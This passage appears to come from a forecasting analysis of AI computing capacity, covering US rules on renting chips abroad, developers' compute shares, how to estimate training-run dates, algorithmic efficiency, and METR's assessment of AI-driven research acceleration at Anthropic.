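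To enforce the limits on stocks, BIS would have required approved companies to report twice a year on the chips at each site, including any lost or not yet installed, and to let officials inspect their records on site. The framework also limited the use of chip-hours. An approved company would have needed permission to rent out capacity for training the most advanced controlled models to a customer based outside the United States and its partners, but not to rent out capacity for inference.

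None of this was ever tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Between those dates, the Commerce Department drafted, and later withdrew, another system based on the size of planned installations. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. Medium-sized installations would have had to accept inspections, and an organisation with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington.

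### Renting instead of buying

Rules on adding chips had left a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If so, counting only the chips inside China would miss that share of the capacity available to its developers.

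The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). The rule also covers part of the installed stock. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of an existing foreign data centre needs permission to start using its chips for such customers.

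The threshold measures how much capacity customers can use at once rather than how many chip-hours they buy. A data centre could rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies for a year, or 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below the threshold. Renting them 7,000 H100s for a month would supply only 5.1 million chip-hours but far exceed it. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent large training runs, which need many chips at the same time. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, but a customer might still be able to rent smaller amounts at many unconnected ones. Capacity split up this way would be more useful for inference than for a large training run.

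Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Huawei had similarly stockpiled memory, but a rental contract gives less protection than stockpiled parts. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. A customer whose provider fails to get one could lose its rented capacity at once, though it would keep any models it had already trained and copied to its own machines.

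## Estimating the date of a training run

The world's total computing capacity overstates what one developer can put into a model, because the chips belong to many owners and most of the chips are used for other work. To estimate the date of a training run, an analyst needs to know how many chips the developer has, how fast it is adding more, and what share it will use for the run.

### One developer's share of the world's chips

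Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The table compares OpenAI with the other four developers that probably had the most compute.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
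| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million. That was 38% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% if they take two. The remaining capacity probably ran smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

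The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much computing capacity it has for frontier models. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, but about half of that capacity went to its cloud business and some of the rest ran other Google products. DeepMind may therefore have had less capacity than OpenAI, which owned almost no chips.

The largest developers' computing power is growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. The next table gives the two companies' capacity in gigawatts.

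| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | No figure |
| 2024 | 0.6 | No figure |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| 2027 (forecast) | "Low double-digit" | 7–8 |

OpenAI disclosed its own figures up to 2025, and the 2026 forecasts come from third parties. Both figures for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts and 7–8 gigawatts, are OpenAI's estimates of a competitor. The 7–8 gigawatt estimate appeared in a document for investors, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. It may be too low. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) reports that a Broadcom conference call pointed to demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, and Broadcom is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. These figures measure demand rather than running chips, so the discounts for late and unfinished sites still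 apply.

This faster growth can't last for many years. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, the more recent estimate, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. A forecast for 2030 should therefore not assume that OpenAI or Anthropic will keep quadrupling their capacity every year.

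### How developers divide their compute

A developer uses only a small part of its chips for the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on running experiments, generating training data and training models they never released.

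They expected companies behind the frontier to devote a higher share of spending to final runs, since a follower can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The figures measure spending rather than arithmetic. Chips probably do less useful work per hour in experiments than in a final run, so final runs likely account for a somewhat higher share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

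Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs again took a tenth of that, they used about 5% of the company's total, equivalent to some 84,000 H100s working all year, or about half a percent of the world's operating capacity. If OpenAI did all this training in three months, the runs would have taken nearly 20% of its compute during those months.

Anthropic spends more on compute for research and training than on compute for serving users. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, and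 serving free users at most 7%.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents. The company counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. These figures are of limited use for dating a training run because they separate research by purpose, while a forecaster needs to separate final runs from experiments.

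A rough check suggests that Anthropic's final runs are small compared with its fleet. At 40% utilisation, the chips it had at the end of 2025 could do about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Kaplan said that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 3% of that amount.

### Surge capacity

Final training runs normally use so few of a developer's chips that the developer can start a much larger run without buying more. It could do this within days by taking chips from experiments, customers or both. Raising a run's share of the fleet from 20% to 60% triples its computing power. If the share stayed the same and the fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take about 14 months.

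Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource", according to Tom's Hardware, which should make it easier to move chips between uses. If Anthropic's chip use roughly matches its spending, it could give 60% of its chips to a single run without taking any from customers. But its researchers would lose most of their chips and have to postpone the experiments that the next model depends on.

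Taking chips from customers is expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, so each dollar of that compute supported almost $7 of revenue. A developer with these returns would rather rent extra chips at several times the normal price than turn customers away. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity when demand exceeded its supply, at a much higher cost than its long-term contracts. A government running an emergency programme, or a company that believed one model would decide its future, might still accept the lost revenue.

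Contracts also make some chips unavailable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use roughly 10% of the compute counted as Anthropic's to host its models for their own customers. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control this kind of capacity and so may be unable to move it to research. Business customers may also have agreements that guarantee them a level of service.

Some of the remaining chips may not work well together. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and each needs its own software. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Trainium2 chips made up about 45% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, and Nvidia chips and TPUs made up the rest. A training run limited to one type of chip could not have used much more than 45% of the total.

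Finally, chips that serve customers may be far apart. Anthropic says its latest agreement with Amazon will expand inference in Asia and Europe, closer to its customers. Those chips would be hard to use for pretraining, which needs fast links between chips. They would be more useful for reinforcement learning, since separate groups of chips can generate the model's attempts and send back only the results.

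Developers can train across sites if the links between them are good enough. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, on several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Another way to grow quickly is to rent chips that are already running. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 site in May 2026, the contract scheduled capacity to rise during May and June, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic (2026) also announced a deal in April for several gigawatts of TPUs, but that capacity will not start to arrive until 2027. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its existing contracts are the best guide to most of what it will have in a year.

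Access to the rented chips is less certain, however. Either side could end the original agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and Tom's Hardware reports that similar terms will apply once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Many large runs take longer than 90 days, so a developer could lose the chips before its run finishes.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing a surge because it would use the same chips in the same buildings, so satellite images and chip sales would look the same. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what all their chips are doing and publish the totals, for example every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. Such reports could show a large shift towards research soon after it began, but they would need more detail to show that a single run was responsible.

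### How long the run takes

Once the developer has chosen the chips, the earlier formula for training compute also gives the length of the run:

run time (seconds) = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they do 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If failures and restarts leave only 90% of the time productive, it takes about 161 days.

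The rated speed here is for 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation of 40% at this rating is the same amount of work as 20% at the 8-bit rating, which was the middle case in the earlier example of realised capacity.

Reinforcement learning can make the run much longer because it uses chips less efficiently. For most of their estimates, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. Suppose a fifth of the arithmetic in the example is reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, with the rest still at 40%. Each part then takes 116 days, and the whole run takes 232 days instead of 145. An analyst who applies the pretraining figure to the whole run would estimate a finish date almost three months too early.

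### How long a run can usefully last

A developer short of chips can train for longer, and frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. It fitted one trend to the compute used for leading language models since 2020, and another to the compute their hardware could have supplied in a full year. The two trends meet in March 2029, when runs would last a year, with a 90% range from early 2028 to late 2030. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

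A year is a soft limit that comes from the value of waiting. Once a run starts, the developer is largely committed to the chips and methods it has chosen, while those available to someone who starts later keep improving. Starting later leaves less time before a given finish date but allows a faster run. If the amount of useful training that a developer can do per day grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the run can't benefit from improvements after it starts, the best length is:

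best run length (years) = 1 ÷ ln(*g*)

If only the number of chips grows, at 2.5-fold a year, the best length for a training run is about 13 months. If better methods also made each operation three times as useful every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined growth would be 7.5-fold and the best length would fall to six months. Epoch AI reached the same six-month limit in the most aggressive scenario of a fuller analysis, which included rising investment as well as better chips and methods. Competition may shorten runs further, since a company can't sell a new model until its training ends.

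These limits on run length would loosen if progress slowed, because a developer that expected few better chips or ideas would have less reason to wait for them. Epoch AI's crossing date moves to 2031 if runs can last three years. A country under export controls might also accept a longer run than a company that can buy new chips freely.

### A full estimate

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of the previous example. On 1 January 2027 it has 1.5 million H100-equivalents in operation, somewhat fewer than OpenAI had a year earlier. It plans to grow its computing capacity 2.5-fold a year, but its new sites open three months late. It will use 20% of its chips for the run and start as soon as those chips can finish it within 180 days.

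| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Useful speed per H100-equivalent (10^15 × 40% utilisation × 90% availability) | 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second |
| H100-equivalents needed to finish in 180 days | 893,000 |
| Fleet needed if the run gets 20% of it | 4.47 million |
| Growth needed from 1.5 million | 2.98-fold |
| Time to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year | 14.3 months |
| Delay to new capacity | 3 months |
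| Start date | Early June 2028 |
| Finish date | Early December 2028 |

The growth takes ln(2.98) ÷ ln(2.5), or 1.19 years. The delay adds a full three months because every planned addition arrives that much later.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges for utilisation and availability come from the earlier example of realised capacity. The range for current capacity is proportionally as wide as Epoch AI's range for OpenAI. The fast growth rate is the one OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025. The other ranges are judgements.

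| Input | Central value | Slower case | Finish is later by | Faster case | Finish is earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fleet given to the run | 20% | 10% | 9 months | 60% | 17 months |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% | 9 months | 66% | 7 months |
| Growth per year | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5 months | 4-fold | 5 months |
| Longest acceptable run | 180 days | 90 days | 6 months | 365 days | 3 months |
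| Delay to new capacity | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | None | 3 months |
| Capacity now | 1.5 million | 1.08 million | 4 months | 1.88 million | 3 months |
| Availability | 90% | 77% | 2 months | 96% | 1 month |

The share of the developer's chips given to the run affects the date most. At 60%, the developer already has 900,000 H100-equivalents for the run, just over the number it needs, so it can start at once and finish by the end of June 2027. Construction delays would not affect this date because the run doesn't need new chips. A 60% share is an extreme case, because the chips would have to be of compatible types and on well-connected sites. If chip types limited the share to 45%, the run would finish in January 2028, about 11 months earlier than in the central case.

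The share has such a large effect partly because outsiders know so little about it. While the developer is still waiting for capacity, halving the share, the utilisation or the current fleet delays the date by about nine months, because the fleet must double once more and it grows 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of the current fleet may be wrong by a quarter, which shifts the date by three or four months, while the share could plausibly differ by a factor of six.

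The growth rate matters more when a developer is further from the computing capacity it needs. A developer under strict export controls, whose capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year, would finish the same run in June 2030, 18 months later than in the central case. It would have a stronger reason to use a larger share of its chips or accept a longer run.

The 180-day limit is a choice rather than a physical constraint. If the developer accepted a year-long run, it could start the run in September 2027 with about 440,000 H100-equivalents and finish in September 2028. A forecast of when the developer will probably finish should use the 180-day limit, because companies prefer to wait for better chips and methods. An estimate of the earliest date it could finish should allow a longer run and a surge.

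The last step is to check whether the developer could use the chips together. In late November 2026, only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene were known to have more than 893,000 H100-equivalents. A developer without a site of that size would have to build one or link several. If that took longer than getting enough chips, the run could start only once the new or linked sites were ready.

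## Whether more capacity means faster capability

The date of a training run is easier to estimate than the abilities of the model it will produce. The step from computing capacity to capability is the least certain part of a forecast because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. In recent years, these improvements have probably contributed more to capability than extra chips have.

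### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Analysts combine it with the amount of hardware in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of growth in effective compute. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms could match the old model's performance with half the compute, effective compute has grown fourfold.

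Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates do too. Chip capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Together they give 15-fold growth in effective compute. To divide the credit, an analyst uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

efficiency's share = ln(6) ÷ (ln(2.5) + ln(6)) = 1.79 ÷ 2.71 = 66%

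If the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about two-thirds of the growth comes from better methods and one-third from more hardware. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, and using that rate lowers the share from better methods to 53%. The 2.5-fold rate is better for a forecast, since training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

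*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80% of all AI progress. The two ends of that range imply very different rates of efficiency improvement. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, a 60% share implies that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and an 80% share implies about 39-fold.

### How analysts estimate efficiency

The usual way to estimate the effect of better methods is to compare models of different sizes and release dates. Suppose that, among models released at about the same time, ten times the training compute adds 10 points on some scale of capability. If a model released a year later scores 7.8 points higher with the same compute, that year's better methods raised capability as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have (10^0.78 ≈ 6).

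This needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models, and no single test does. GPT-2 would fail every question on a modern benchmark, and a modern model would get nearly full marks on the tests people used for GPT-2. Ho and colleagues therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical technique from school testing. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best explain the scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary by hugobowne, explains that a model doesn't have to take every test, because its scores on the ones it took place it on the common scale.

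An older approach measures progress by a model's error in predicting text. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), a gain of 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The newer estimate is higher partly because text prediction misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

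Both approaches share some weaknesses. Newer models tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and size. Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, in which case the small models' own training compute understates the total compute needed to make them. Developers also rarely disclose how much compute they used.

The last problem may have made estimates of efficiency gains too low if, as Kaplan said of Anthropic's models, outsiders usually overestimate training compute. Suppose analysts think a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26, and compare it with a model from two years earlier whose compute they know. They will attribute to hardware a threefold gain that came from better methods. If efficiency actually rose sixfold a year, they would estimate a rise of about 3.5-fold a year.

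The NanoGPT speedrun measures training efficiency directly on a small scale. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard fastest on standard hardware, and may change only the training method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Halving the training time takes about 70 such gains, so it would cost around $175,000 if the cost per gain stayed the same. Gains on a tiny model may not carry over to a large one, but the cost shows that efficiency doesn't improve by itself.

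### METR's study of Anthropic

If better methods matter this much, capability could grow faster even while computing capacity keeps growing at the same rate. That seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating its research, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

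Anthropic gave METR unusual access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area of work, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

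The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The table shows how much the result depends on how the data are analyzed.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff |
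| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure | 1.7 times |

The last figure comes from the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

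METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much to progress as before. Suppose hardware had supplied a third of the earlier progress and efficiency the rest. If total progress then doubled while hardware's contribution stayed the same, hardware's share would fall to a sixth, and efficiency would contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

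METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. It thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff who answered informal polls on Slack said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

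*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research, which also needs compute for experiments, and because better algorithms are only one source of progress.

The public can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it said readers have to trust its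 judgement more than is ideal.

It also listed reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and reinforcement learning improves models most on those tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

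The 1.4 figure is probably the better one for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's own rate was faster, but that may be partly because it had been behind on the index and was catching up, as Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Todd also suggested a hardware explanation for the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview, a larger kind of model that Anthropic introduced in the first half of 2026. The model cost about five times as much to use, which might mean it was about five times as large. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculated that it took about 10^27 FLOP to train. If so, the jump would have been a one-off gain from a much larger run. METR's finding is evidence against larger runs explaining the whole acceleration, but Mythos Preview may still be an exception, because Kaplan said only that *most* of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26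 FLOP.

### Why compute may matter more than its share suggests

Kaplan agrees that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability, but in the same essay he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to final training runs, and much of the rest was in effect spending on future efficiency.

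AI agents that do research also need chips. In a September 2026 disclosure, Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, those agents did much of the work, and they all used computing capacity. Compute for inference and experiments could therefore have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute didn't cause it.

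OpenAI gives hardware more credit for its own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company's pretraining results improved steeply during 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. METR reached almost the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. The companies may really differ, but Pachocki was also explaining pretraining results alone, while METR was explaining scores on finished models. Pachocki's explanation also implies a long delay between buying chips and seeing the benefit, which makes it harder to connect the growth of capacity with any particular model.

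A forecaster mainly needs to know how much efficiency gains would slow if growth in the supply of compute slowed. The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take under two extreme assumptions. In the first, efficiency improves sixfold a year whatever happens to hardware. In the second, efficiency growth rises and falls in proportion to hardware growth.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Efficiency independent of hardware | Efficiency proportional to hardware growth |
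|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.6-fold | 3.1 years | 5.0 years |
| None | 3.9 years | Never |

The growth of computing capacity is a weak guide if efficiency is independent of hardware, because stopping that growth completely would delay the thousandfold increase by only about 16 months. If efficiency depends on hardware, capacity growth is an excellent guide, because even slowing it from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold would delay the increase by nearly two and a half years.

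Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue for the second view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. If growth in one slowed, growth in the other would too.

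Past data can't test the assumption very well. When compute and algorithms both improve steadily, an analyst can't tell whether one depends on the other. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried six ways of predicting benchmark scores, some from training compute and some from release date, and based its final forecasts on release date. Release date can predict about as well as chip counts while both trends are smooth, but it can't help predict what happens when the supply of chips changes.

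The relation between compute and task length has not been stable either. Time horizons originally doubled about every seven months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that among more recent models they double about every three and a half months. In Epoch AI's trend, frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months throughout. Each doubling of compute therefore came with about 0.7 doublings of task length at first and about 1.5 later. A forecaster who had fitted the relation to the older models would have expected about half as many doublings of task length as followed.

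Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have been training their models. Progress seems to have sped up mostly in the areas developers targeted with reinforcement learning, so a measure built on coding tasks probably exaggerates the general trend.

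The proportional view also has trouble explaining METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute. The independent view goes too far the other way, since it implies that researchers would learn just as much with no new chips to experiment on. The truth is likely somewhere between the two views, and where it lies may change as AI does more of the research. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have since modelled this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR summarised in July 2026. They examine whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself. If so, capability might accelerate for some time on a fixed stock of chips.

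ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a developer that gives up a large share of its compute also loses less ground than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, losing half of it sets a developer back about three months. This estimate assumes that the loss doesn't harm the developer's research, which is again the disputed point.

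### Pretraining loss

Someone who doubts that capacity is a good guide to capability could instead use pretraining loss, a measure Pachocki proposes that is closer to the models themselves. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, where 0 would mean perfect prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average), and 0.76 means about 47%.

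These figures are for OpenAI's own internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI's staff had been setting for more than a year. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

Loss is a useful measure because it falls smoothly, covers models from GPT-3.5 to the present, and improves whether the cause is more chips, better methods or AI researchers. But it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's examples of how much this omission matters.

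| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

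GPT-4.5 also fell short of OpenAI's own standards. Josh You told Transformer that he believes the company considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to reason and to work as agents during that period, but an analyst watching only loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

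These examples show that pretraining is only one of the ways to use chips to make AI more capable. Compute is still important, because reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it and reasoning models use more of it for each answer.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict each time. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure for its MAI-2 base model, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and it already used the same tokens. Loss may also have a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki warns that as models approach that floor, small improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so progress could look slower than it is.

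### Capability indices and the share of research done by AI

Indices such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measure finished models, so they include the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. Kaplan prefers them for this reason. Their main weakness is that developers can train for the kind of task that benchmarks contain. They also need a steady supply of harder tests, which test makers are struggling to provide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. An index also can only record capabilities that a model already has.

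The share of research done by AI is closer to an early warning. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90% of it. If AI is going to break the past relationship between chips and progress, this share should rise first. METR, in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

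This share is hard to convert into a rate of progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that individual researchers are at least twice as productive. The companies also define and publish these measures themselves, so an outsider can't produce them without the developer's cooperation. Counting chips and data centres has the great advantage of not needing that cooperation.

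### What capacity can bound

Computing capacity limits how much computation a training run can use and how many experiments and automated researchers a developer can run at once. These limits are firm for a given date, apart from the counting and timing errors already described.

The size of the final run is much less useful as a ceiling on capability. At the speeds used in the earlier estimate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 18,000 H100-equivalents running for 180 days. Google's Papillion site had more than four times that many in August 2024. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so many companies had enough chips to train one but lacked something else, such as the methods, the data or the staff.

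Total research compute gives a better ceiling. If the final training run uses a tenth of that compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, developing such a model from scratch would need about 180,000 H100-equivalents for the same six months. Far fewer companies have that many. The ceiling doesn't apply to a developer that can copy methods others have tested.

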